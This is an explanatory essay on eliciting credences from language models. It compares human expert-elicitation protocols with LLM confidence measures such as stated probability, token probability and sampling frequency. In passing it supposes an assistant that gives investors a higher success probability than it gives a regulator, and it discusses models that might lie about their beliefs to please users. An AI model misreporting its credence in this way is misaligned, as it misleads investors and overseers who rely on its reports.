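# Treating a language model as an expert witness: how to elicit its credences

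## How do decision analysts get honest probabilities out of human experts?

Expert elicitation is a planned way of questioning knowledgeable people to express their uncertainty as probabilities that others can use. Engineers use it for nuclear installations, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for food risks, and statisticians for medical trials too small to settle a question alone. People usually turn to it because data are missing. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in polyarteritis nodosa, a rare inflammation of the arteries. By the standard calculation the trial needed 513 patients, but the organisers expected to recruit 40. So they asked specialists what they expected, turned the answers into a probability distribution, and used that as the starting point for analysing the trial.

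People now turn to language models because of the same shortage of data, and the models will give a probability for almost anything. Decision analysts have learned over some fifty years not to take a person's first number at face value. Whether their methods also work on language models depends on the assumptions they are based on about whoever is answering. Those assumptions are easier to see with human experts, so we start with them.

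### Credence and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Uncertain Judgements* (O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues, 2006), a long review of the elicitation literature, distinguishes credences from frequencies using the example of a timber company that wants to know how much wood a new species of tree will yield on its land. Suppose that on 25% of all sites the species yields more than 45 cubic metres per tree on average. An expert's probability that it will do so on this site need not be 0.25, because the site was not chosen at random. She knows its latitude, altitude and geology, and no other site is quite like it. Her probability reflects what she knows, and a colleague who knows different things can reasonably give a different one.

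An expert is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims she gives a probability of 70% are true. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. If she gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may still be perfectly calibrated, since three in ten such events should fail to happen. A well-calibrated expert can also be uninformative. Someone who knows that 60% of drug trials of some kind succeed, and who answers 60% for every one of them, will be well calibrated but no help in identifying which trials are more likely to succeed.

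### What a language model does when it answers

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probability. At this stage the model simply continues documents, so if it is given a question about a drug trial, it may answer it or produce four more questions in the style of an exam paper, since either can follow a question in print.

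A second stage of training turns the model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of helpful replies, then reward it for replies that human raters or automatic graders prefer, which makes such replies more probable. Many current models also learn to write out long working before they answer. The model still samples its reply token by token, so an assistant that answers "0.60" may answer "0.65" to the same question a minute later. In their ordinary form, both stages train the model towards other people's text and graders' verdicts, without checking its replies against any belief of its own.

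Suppose an analyst asks such an assistant how likely a phase 3 drug trial is to meet its primary endpoint. Phase 3 is the large, late test that a company runs before it applies for approval, and the primary endpoint is the outcome, named in advance, that determines whether the trial succeeds. The model's direct answer is 0.60. The trial and all its numbers, here and later, are made up.

### An elicitation from start to finish

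A human specialist might also have said 0.60. A trained analyst would not write that down and go home.

Decision analysts start by wording the question precisely. If they ask whether a trial will "meet" its endpoint, they need to specify whether beating placebo at only one of two doses counts, and how to treat a change of endpoint halfway through the trial. Otherwise, two specialists who read the question differently can give 0.60 and 0.40 without disagreeing about the drug. Hartley (2020), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, lists ambiguous, vague and under-specified questions among the main reasons why competent experts give different answers.

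In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes from start to finish a workshop he ran in July 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health. Five experts judged how common long-term illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease would be among people aged 85 and over in 2035. The form that structures such a workshop has a field for the exact definition of the quantity, and all the experts must agree on that definition before anyone gives a number.

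Training comes next, and it matters. In the 2014 workshop, the experts spent the whole morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of the relevant evidence, and turned to the real quantity only at 14:15. People tend to judge by whatever comes to mind first, so the dossier keeps the less memorable studies in view. When EFSA first tried a procedure without meetings, it emailed its experts detailed instructions, and O'Hagan reports that their answers showed they had either not read them or not understood them. Jiang and colleagues suggest practising on a harmless question, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon.

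The facilitator then asks for the expert's judgment in more than one way. The experts in the workshop first wrote down, privately, the lowest and highest values they found plausible. The facilitator told them to imagine a report that the true value was just outside that range, and to widen the range unless they would think the report was probably wrong. They then gave the median, the value they thought the truth was equally likely to fall above or below, and finally the quartiles, which divide the range into four equally likely parts, without having to name a probability at any point in this round.

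For a single event like the drug trial, analysts can use the betting wheel, which Hartley describes. The expert says which is more likely, the trial succeeding or a spun wheel stopping in its coloured sector. The analyst enlarges or shrinks the sector until the two seem equally likely to her. If that happens when 60% of the wheel is coloured, her probability is 0.60. If she had said 0.75 when asked outright, the analyst shows her both numbers and asks her to reconcile them.

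Some questions are better split. In the 2014 case the government wanted a number of illnesses, N, but nobody asked the experts for N. O'Hagan broke it into a product:

N = R × (1 + X/100) × P

Here R is the rate of long-term illness per person in 2012, P is the number of people aged 85 and over in 2035, and X is the percentage change in the rate between the two dates. Good data existed for R and official projections for P, so only X needed an expert. Splitting the question this way works because the three quantities seemed independent, meaning that learning about one would not change anyone's beliefs about the others. When the quantities are dependent, the analyst also has to ask about the dependence, and O'Hagan notes that there is essentially no research on which such questions people answer reliably.

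Splitting a question into categories introduces its own bias, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are given. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. One version of the form had a single box for "less than 60", which received an average probability of 0.077. The other version split the same range into two boxes, which together received 0.104. The sample was small, and O'Hagan does not rely on the result.

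Some analysts also score their experts on seed questions, mixed in with the rest, whose answers the analysts know and the experts do not. They sometimes use a proper scoring rule, under which experts get the best expected score by stating their true credences. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, examined 33 studies that used seed questions, run between 2006 and March 2015, and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

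With several experts, someone has to combine the answers. The simplest formula is a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that sum to 1

Suppose three specialists put the drug trial's chance of success at 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70. Equal weights yield 0.55. If the analyst trusts the pessimist most and sets the weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.24 + 0.165 + 0.07 = 0.475, which is below one half. Mathematics alone can't settle which method to use. O'Hagan cites a proof that no fixed pooling formula can satisfy two reasonable consistency requirements at once. The alternative is to let the experts talk until they agree, but this lets rank and loud voices influence the result, and a group that wants to finish can become overconfident.

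The last step is to write a record that lets a stranger see how the final distribution came about, which is easy to get wrong. In the 2014 workshop, the group settled on a probability of 0.2 that the rate of illness would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five experts had privately given that event less than 0.25. O'Hagan says that the facilitator questioned the figure and that the experts had reasons for it. Nobody wrote those reasons down, and he concedes that a reader "will rightly wonder" about the figure.

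### The biases and the four protocols

One of the two human failings that most shaped these procedures is overconfidence. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 95% sure contain the true value, the ranges contain it less often than that, in some studies only about 65% of the time. Part of the reason may be that people have little sense of what 95% confidence means. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport, a trip that Google Maps estimated at 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result is why he prefers to ask for quartiles rather than the 95% ranges that other analysts use.

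The other failing is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. O'Hagan asked about 180 people on his courses how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. Half gave the probability that the figure exceeded 8 million and then the probability that it exceeded 2 million, and the other half answered in the opposite order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to *both* questions. He ran the exercise in ten courses, and the pattern held in all of them apart from a single reversal in one. This is why the facilitator in the 2014 workshop supplied no figures in the private round. The experts also named both ends of the range before the middle, because two anchors on opposite sides should roughly cancel.

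Analysts have combined the steps into protocols, four of which matter here. In Cooke's classical model, analysts question experts separately and combine their answers with a formula that weights each expert by performance on seed questions. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds, and the analyst pools the answers from the last round. In SHELF, the protocol of the 2014 workshop, experts compare their private judgements face to face and then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing it all. In IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert answers alone, discusses the differences with the others, and answers alone again. The analyst then combines the second answers.

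Nobody knows which elicitation protocol is best. A fair comparison would randomly assign many real experts to protocols and test them on many questions whose answers later became known, and O'Hagan knows of no such experiment. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports a lack of evidence behind the recommendations on almost every choice an analyst has to make. Jiang and colleagues recommend IDEA for rare diseases on practical grounds, because seed questions are hard to write where so little is known and a SHELF meeting means flying in specialists from several countries. A protocol's good reputation is therefore modest evidence that it works on human experts, and weaker evidence that it would work on anything else, such as a language model.

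### What elicitation takes for granted

This procedure depends on six assumptions about the expert. Human experts satisfy them imperfectly, and much of the procedure exists to compensate for this.

The *existence* assumption is that the expert has a credence to report. If she has none, the interview will still produce a number, but it will depend more on the question than on the expert. This worry applies to people as well as machines. O'Hagan and colleagues conclude from the psychological research that probabilities "are not pre-formed numbers just waiting to be expressed". People work them out on the spot, in ways that depend heavily on context. Even so, a forester who has never thought about the yield of a given site may still have knowledge stable enough to lead her to roughly the same figure on different days, and for most purposes that is enough to count as a credence.

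*Unity* is the assumption that a single credence lies behind all of an expert's answers and decisions about a question. Asking in several ways makes sense only if unity holds, because the analyst treats the answers as noisy measurements of that credence. If each question produces a separate belief, the average of the answers doesn't measure anything, and a probability given in an interview doesn't help predict what the expert will do afterwards. The census exercise is consistent with both possibilities. Analysts interpret it as showing one belief distorted by the anchor, which is usually a reasonable assumption about people.

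An expert also needs *access*, the ability to tell what her credence is. Someone may act on an accurate sense of risk without knowing what number to put on it. The Heathrow drivers seem to have had a usable notion of "very likely" but no way to tell 95% from near certainty. An expert in this position gives a sincere but wrong report, and paying her to be more honest will not improve it.

*Incentive* means that the expert can be given reason to report what she believes. Hartley lists personal interest among the standard explanations for disagreement between experts. For example, a person who holds a stock is a poor judge of it. O'Hagan suggests a subtler pressure than money, which is that people introduced as experts may narrow their ranges to look expert, or widen them for fear of being proved wrong. Where the incentive assumption fails, the expert's number serves some purpose other than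 reporting her belief, and a scoring rule helps only if she cares about the score.

Weighting experts by *track record* assumes that their performance on seed questions, whose answers are known, predicts their performance on questions whose answers are unknown. If it doesn't, the weighting may give more influence to experts who are good at the wrong thing. Seed questions still do better than the obvious substitutes, publication records and years of experience, which predicted accuracy poorly in work cited by Jiang and colleagues. Colson and Cooke find that performance-weighted combinations are more accurate and more informative than equally weighted ones. But O'Hagan points out that such tests use some seed questions to predict performance on other seed questions. The questions people need experts to answer usually have no known answers to check against.

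The last assumption is *independence*, which means that panel members' errors are partly unrelated. Averaging helps because one person's mistake offsets another's. If ten specialists have all learned from the same misleading review article, their average reproduces the article's error, and their agreement makes the error look well supported. Hartley treats correlation from shared experience as one of the main difficulties in combining experts' judgments by the laws of probability. O'Hagan makes the point more simply in a checklist for facilitators, which says that an argument does not become twice as valid because two people make it.

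### Two different aims

An analyst may want a probability that accurately predicts what happens or one that honestly reports what the expert believes, and people often confuse these aims. In *What is a good forecast?*, an essay on weather forecasting, Murphy (1993) says a forecast has "quality" when it matches what happens and "consistency" when it matches the forecaster's own judgement.

Correcting an expert's probability can easily make it more accurate but less faithful to what the expert believes. Suppose that events a specialist puts at 0.80 have happened 60% of the time. If she gives the drug trial 0.80 and the analyst writes down 0.60, the corrected figure is probably a better guide to the trial, but it is no longer what she thinks. Hartley considers such a correction reasonable when a single decision maker is consulting outside experts, but inappropriate when the experts make the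 decision themselves as a group.

Pooling raises the same difficulty. O'Hagan asks of any combined distribution, "Whose probability distribution is this?" The 0.55 from averaging three specialists may be the best number available, though two of the three would reject it. SHELF assigns the result to its imaginary impartial observer, which at least makes clear that nobody in the room holds it. A candid expert can also be mistaken. Jiang and colleagues say that elicitation cannot ensure accurate beliefs, and advise checking them against the trial's data afterwards.

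Winkler showed that a rule that rewards people based on their stated probabilities and the outcome can keep them honest or grade them, but that only a logarithmic rule can do both.

Whether quality or consistency matters for the model's 0.60 depends on who is asking. An investor deciding whether to buy the drug company's shares needs only quality, and can correct the figure or average it with others. Someone checking whether the assistant is candid about its own uncertainty needs consistency, and each such correction takes them further from what they want to know. If averaging twenty of the model's answers forecast trials better than one answer does, that would be useful to the investor, but the person checking for candour still wouldn't know whether 0.60 was what the model believed.

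## Does a language model have credences at all?

Asking whether 0.60 is what the model believes assumes that it believes something about the trial. This assumption rarely causes trouble with human specialists. They may work out their probabilities on the spot, as O'Hagan and colleagues concluded, but they do so using what they know about drugs. The assumption might fail more completely for a language model, which could produce sentences containing probabilities without having any degree of belief about the trial.

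*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers who say a model is 75% confident mean it literally. It also argues that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Even if they do, it argues, the usual measurements may not track those credences, in which case most of what researchers say about models' confidence could be false.

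### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

The question of whether language models have credences arises because researchers who say "the model is 75% confident" seem to mean it literally. Keeling and Street consider two readings on which the model need not have credences. On the first, the phrase describes the probability of a next token, but researchers attribute confidence to models about many matters besides which token comes next. On the second, the number is a useful signal that engineers have extracted from the system, like the reading on a gauge. That doesn't fit researchers' stated aim, which is often a model that is honest about its own uncertainty. Some of them also worry that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, and this worry makes sense only if producing good numbers differs from reporting one's own confidence.

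This is an argument about what researchers intend, and someone who only wants good forecasts is free to intend less.

### Why a token probability is not a credence

A language model computes probabilities of words, which can't simply be treated as its credences. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan points out that people only ever ask the underlying model how a fragment of text might continue. He thinks this still holds after the second stage of training. Suppose the question about the drug trial comes at the end of a press release from the drug's manufacturer. Press releases are upbeat, so a good model of text should give "Yes" a higher probability, even though nothing about the drug has changed.

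Keeling and Street try out several rules for getting from tokens to propositions. To see how the rules fail, suppose an analyst asks whether the trial will meet its endpoint, and the model assigns these (made-up) probabilities to the first word of its answer:

| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 |
| "yes", "sure", "absolutely" | 0.08 |
| "No" | 0.30 |
| "no", "nope" | 0.02 |
| "probably" | 0.12 |
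| "unlikely" | 0.05 |
| anything else | 0.03 |

The simplest rule equates the credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.40, but this ignores the other ways of agreeing. Adding them gives 0.48. The denials add up to only 0.32, though, so the two sides don't sum to 1. The obvious repair is to divide the affirmative share by the total for both sides:

0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32) = 0.60

This result happens to match the model's direct answer, but the calculation leaves out "probably" and "unlikely", which express an attitude to the trial as clearly as "Yes" does. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to include them. A 12% chance of saying "probably" involves two scales, one for how likely the word is and one for how much confidence it expresses, and nobody has a principled way to merge them. Rewording the question would also change the whole table, and there is no particular reason to treat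 any one wording as the right one.

These failures show that a credence isn't simply a token probability. Token probabilities could still be evidence of a credence, just as a witness's hesitation can be evidence of doubt without measuring it.

### Why repeating the question doesn't settle it

The model's written answer has a related problem. Sampling is random, so if the model has a credence, it is partly a matter of chance whether the number it writes matches. Asking a hundred times evens out the chance, but the result then depends on settings that the user controls. The main one is temperature, T, which determines how strongly the program favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token k a raw score x_k, the token's probability is

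p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only live answers, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it rises to 0.69, at T = 2 it falls to 0.55, and near T = 0 the model says "Yes" practically every time. If the model has a credence about the trial, the user presumably doesn't change it by turning a dial.

Keeling and Street think this distortion is fixable. The analyst can set T = 1, the value that developers typically use in training, and let the program draw from all the tokens instead of a shortlist. But the analyst still needs a reason to expect the frequencies to match the credence. A human specialist with a credence of 0.60, asked ten times whether the trial will succeed, would probably say yes all ten times or refuse to give a yes-or-no answer, rather than say yes six times and no four times. If a model's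 sampling frequencies do reflect its credence, they do so through some mechanism that people lack, and Keeling and Street leave open whether anyone will find one.

### Credences as inner states

All this assumes Keeling and Street's view that a credence is a real state inside the system that, together with the system's desires, causes its behaviour. To show that models have such states, we would have to show that credences best explain what models can do. One of their examples is a model that moves through a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left", then describes the layout correctly. The model may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may have learned patterns in language that yield the right words without any such states.

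Evidence from inside models gives a little support to the view that they have credences. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones better than chance, so the activations carry some information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could also do this if the model had *desires* that tended to line up with the facts. A state that separates true statements from false ones also need not come in degrees, which a credence must.

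In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for counting a model's internal state as a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the state to be mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can check this only on settled facts, where the true statements are nearly the same ones that are widely accepted or easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that classified common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

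*Coherence* requires the state to roughly follow the laws of logic or probability and to stay stable when a claim is reworded. If the model's credence in success is 0.60, its credence in failure should be about 0.40. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. But properties other than truth also pass this test, including "most Westerners believe this", so a coherent state could be tracking opinion.

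A state has *uniformity* if the model encodes truth in the same way whatever the subject, so that a method developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about drugs. An analyst eliciting credences needs this standard more than any other. Nobody can check a model's accuracy on an unfinished trial, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein exclude future events from their test material. The analyst has to use a method developed on questions with known answers, and uniformity would justify doing so. But uniformity is also the standard that Herrmann and Levinstein report evidence against, though they call the evidence weak. In work by Marks and Tegmark, the pattern that separates true from false sometimes differed between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

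Finally, *use* requires the state to influence what the model writes, in the way a belief would. In the paper's example, a model is told it is raining and has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. It picks the umbrella. Researchers then alter the activations that encode "umbrellas help keep people dry", pushing them towards "false". If the model now picks the newspaper, the state influenced its choice. Most cases are harder to judge, because true beliefs are useful both for informing and for deceiving, and the model would write different things in each case.

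Herrmann and Levinstein argue for looking inside language models for beliefs, even though people attributed beliefs to one another successfully for thousands of years before anyone could examine a living brain. Their reason is that researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, whereas its behaviour offers little evidence because models don't make long-term plans and can't collect on a bet. The point about access still stands, but the point about behaviour has become weaker since 2024. Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and tools, now provide a good deal of behaviour to interpret. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes how they break a large task into parts, write the code, test it, and revise the plan when something fails.

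### Credences as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists think such behaviour is what matters. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition by the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Daniel Dennett, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), held that any such system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) stresses that very simple creatures can have beliefs in this sense, and that neither consciousness nor intelligence is required.

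An interpretationist tests whether the model has a credence of 0.60 by checking whether that hypothesis predicts what the model does. The analyst can ask it for betting odds, have it advise a client about the company's shares, or let it plan the hospital's drug orders for next year. Smolin and Wilder ran a test of this kind, and a single inferred number predicted the most capable models' answers to many different prompts fairly well.

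Interpretationists infer beliefs and desires together, which makes it hard to isolate a credence. An assistant that gives the trial a 0.60 chance of success and then advises a client against buying the shares may have a lower credence than it stated, or it may be averse to losses. An analyst needs to see many decisions to distinguish the two. Definitions that ignore decisions are easier to apply but less informative. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) treats a model as believing something if it consistently says so when asked, but acknowledges that question-answering gives a narrow view of belief. Collecting more answers of the same kind can't settle whether they report an underlying belief.

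Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. A small change in a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to a single set of beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that beliefs exist but are not shared across conversations. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people while its beliefs stay the same. The second reply should worry anyone trying to elicit a model's credences, because it implies that the model has beliefs but is willing to lie about them. It is also too easy to use, since it can explain away almost any inconsistency unless something other than the model's statements shows what it believes.

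*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) offers a more modest defence, which distinguishes having an ability from displaying it on every occasion. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but usually because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", much as a person might misread small print. People also make systematic errors, as in O'Hagan's census exercise, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. The defence works as long as someone can explain the errors and a stable core of answers remains once they are set aside. There is no sharp threshold for how large that core must be, and it may be large for well-documented drugs and missing for obscure ones.

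Coding agents strengthen the interpretationist case, but Goldstein and Levinstein still consider it unsettled. The user sets the agent's goals, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, and its dispositions may be a patchwork produced by different stages of training and the instructions it has received.

### Credences as part of a role

Shanahan's own view is more sceptical. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), he and two co-authors treat the model as a simulator that can generate many characters. A character can appear to have beliefs if the model plays it convincingly, but they consider it inappropriate to ascribe beliefs to the chatbot itself. They describe it as "role-play all the way down", with no underlying actor who has opinions of their own. On this view, the 0.60 is what a careful pharmaceutical analyst might say at this point in the conversation.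 If the prompt had called for a hopeful salesman, 0.80 would have been equally in character. Answers that follow the suggested character more closely than they follow the facts about the trial would be evidence for this view.

Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring what a trained model does from what its training rewards, a step that often leads people to such scepticism. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth along the way. Likewise, a model trained to predict the words of well-informed analysts may do it partly by keeping track of which drugs work. This seems right, but the model could still be only playing a role, because the same medical knowledge would help it play both the analyst and the salesman. A novelist who writes both parts also has her own opinion of the drug, and whether the model has anything comparable is an open question.

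In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan himself finds little to distinguish role-play from the real thing when an assistant makes plans for a user and carries them out by sending emails and buying things. For example, if an assistant playing a cautious analyst sells a client's shares, the client no longer owns them. An elicitor who wants to predict such actions can use the character's credence without first deciding whether the model holds it too.

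Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, "0.60" in a model's reply isn't a report of anything, true or false. But the argument assumes that models lack the relevant intentions, which is close to what is in dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein also distinguish whether a speaker's words mean anything from whether she has beliefs, using the example of someone who reads French sentences aloud phonetically. So even if a model's words are meaningless, it doesn't follow that the model has no beliefs. Conversely, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a theory on which models' words do have meaning, because of how they map onto the world, and objects that this wouldn't show that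 models have mental states.

### What an elicitor loses if there is no credence

Grzankowski and colleagues recommend attributing undemanding states such as beliefs to chatbots by default, and withdrawing the attribution when evidence defeats it. This is a sensible working rule for elicitation, provided the analyst looks for such evidence. Because the attribution could fail, it is also worth knowing what would be left without it.

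If a language model had no credences, it would make little difference to the investor. A well-calibrated 0.60 helps to price the shares whether or not it reflects a belief, and the investor can check calibration by comparing forecasts with outcomes, without a theory of belief. In Murphy's terms, the forecasts could still have quality but not consistency, because there would be no judgement for them to match.

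If a model has no credences, it can't be honest or dishonest about them. Suppose an assistant working for the drug company gives investors a probability of 0.85 and gives the regulator 0.60 for the same claim. If its credence is 0.60, it misreported that credence to the investors, and if it did so to mislead them, it lied. If it has no credence, the regulator can still object that the two statements conflict, that the higher one is badly calibrated, and that the difference favours the company. These complaints are serious and may be enough to act on, but the regulator can't say that the assistant hid what it thought. Smolin and Wilder note that evaluators who measure deception already assume that the model has beliefs.

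The same goes for hidden knowledge. Researchers might find information in a model's activations that would have improved its forecast, and the developer would want to know why the answer didn't reflect it. But this is concealment only if the model believed one thing and said another.

Proper scoring rules would also lose part of their purpose. One such rule, the Brier score, penalises a stated probability q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and by q² if it doesn't. For an expert whose credence is p, the expected penalty is

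p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p, so she does best by saying what she believes. Without a p, the formula gives the model no reason to prefer one answer to another. A developer could still score its forecasts against actual outcomes and train it to reduce the penalty, which may well make the forecasts better. It couldn't make them more sincere.

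## Which of a model's outputs counts as its credence?

Suppose the assistant does have a credence about the drug trial. An analyst still has to find it in something the model produces. Without looking at the model's activations there are three places to look, and they can give quite different numbers. For the trial, an analyst might get these (made-up) results:

| What the analyst does | Result |
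|---|---|
| Asks for the probability that the trial will succeed | 0.60 |
| Asks whether "the trial will meet its primary endpoint" is true or false, and looks up the probability of each answer | 0.75 |
| Asks for a yes-or-no prediction twenty times, letting the model reason first, and counts 18 yeses | 0.90 |

If the company's shares are worth buying only when the chance of success is above 0.70, an investor who relies on the stated probability should not buy, while one who relies on the token probability or the sampling frequency should.

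### The stated probability

The simplest procedure is to ask. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a typical prompt. It shows the model a question with the model's own answer and asks how confident it is that the answer is correct, from 0 for "completely unsure" to 100 for "absolutely certain". The analyst then rescales the reply. On a scale from l to u, a reply of c becomes

(c − l) / (u − l)

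so 60 on a scale of 0–100 and 12 on a scale of 0–20 both become 0.60. The labels at the ends need care. Someone who is completely unsure whether a trial will succeed should give it about 50%, not 0, so for a forecast it's safer to define 0 as certain failure and 100 as certain success.

Models write some numbers much more often than others. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, put questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions to six models. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values available. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and was right 85% of the time when it did.

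The models adapted poorly when the scale changed, which suggests they were not just rounding their probabilities as people do. On a scale of 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, but multiples of five made up at least 58% of every model's replies. Qwen3-30B gave values clearly outside that scale 21% of the time. On a scale of 60 to 100, the replies stayed bunched near the top and became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

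A confidence scale of 0–20 worked best, and switching to it is an easy way to get a modest improvement. Dai and Wang measured how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, as a ratio to how well the model did on the questions. The ratio equals 1 when the confidence loses no information. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised it from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, but only from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2.

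Small models can badly overstate their confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions. On average they stated a confidence of 95% or more in 91.7% of their replies, although most of them got only 59–76% of the questions right. Correcting the numbers afterwards doesn't help much. An analyst may learn that a certain model is right 70% of the time when it states 95%, but if the model states 95% both for questions it nearly always gets right and for questions it usually gets wrong, the corrected figure will be 70% for both. Larger models or more detailed prompts may give better results, since Cacioli tested only small models with a single minimal prompt and always took the most likely token.

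### The token probability

To get a token probability, the analyst shows the model a claim, asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False, and looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. The analyst then divides the probability of A by the total for both letters, as in the earlier example with "Yes" and "No". For the trial, A has a probability of 0.66 and B has 0.22, so the result is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75. Restricting the answer to two letters avoids most of the trouble with "Yes", "sure" and "probably". However, this method requires token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their best models.

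When an answer isn't a single letter, researchers usually take the geometric mean of the probabilities of its n tokens:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", again compete for probability. The text before the answer matters even more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took the answers that five open models gave to four sets of questions and changed only the text before each answer. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

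The change of text also altered how the answers ranked. A right answer got a higher token probability than a wrong one 76% of the time in the original prompt, but only 57% of the time after the bare question, barely better than chance. With stated confidence, the figure was 70%, so a researcher could have made either method look better by choosing where to read the token probabilities.

Training a model to be an assistant distorts its token probabilities further, by pushing probability towards replies that earned rewards. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared models before and after this training and found that it raised their confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an assistant's probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but that recomputing them at a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this. For the trial, this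 correction turns 0.75 into 0.61. The study warned that heavier training might cause distortions that this correction can't fix, and the warning looks justified. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared otherwise identical models with a reasoning mode on and off. In some cases, a high answer probability predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

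### The sampling frequency

To measure a sampling frequency, the analyst asks the same question N times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and divides the number in each group by N. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, have a second language model do the grouping, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. Small samples give rough results. The standard error is

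√(p(1 − p) / N)

so six matching answers out of ten give 0.60 with a standard error of 0.15, and it takes about a hundred to bring that down to 0.05.

If the model replies with a single token, repeated sampling only estimates that token's probability, and takes more compute than reading the probability directly. If the model writes sentences or reasons before answering, sampling measures something different, because how often an answer appears then reflects all the wordings and lines of reasoning that lead to it, which nobody could list in advance.

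There is a reason to expect these frequencies to be calibrated in base models, which have had only the first stage of training. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would then predict text better if it moved some probability away from its majority answers, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training does this only if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. They tested models from four families on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned step by step, which makes the outcome hard to predict at the start. Unfortunately, assistants were not reliably calibrated either, and most people consult assistants that reason first.

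The typical problem with sampling is that a model can make the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when the model's most likely answer is wrong and fifteen further samples all agree with it. The wrong answer then has a sampling frequency of 1.0, and more samples only make it look better supported. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that methods that look for disagreement to detect errors did worse than chance on these cases.

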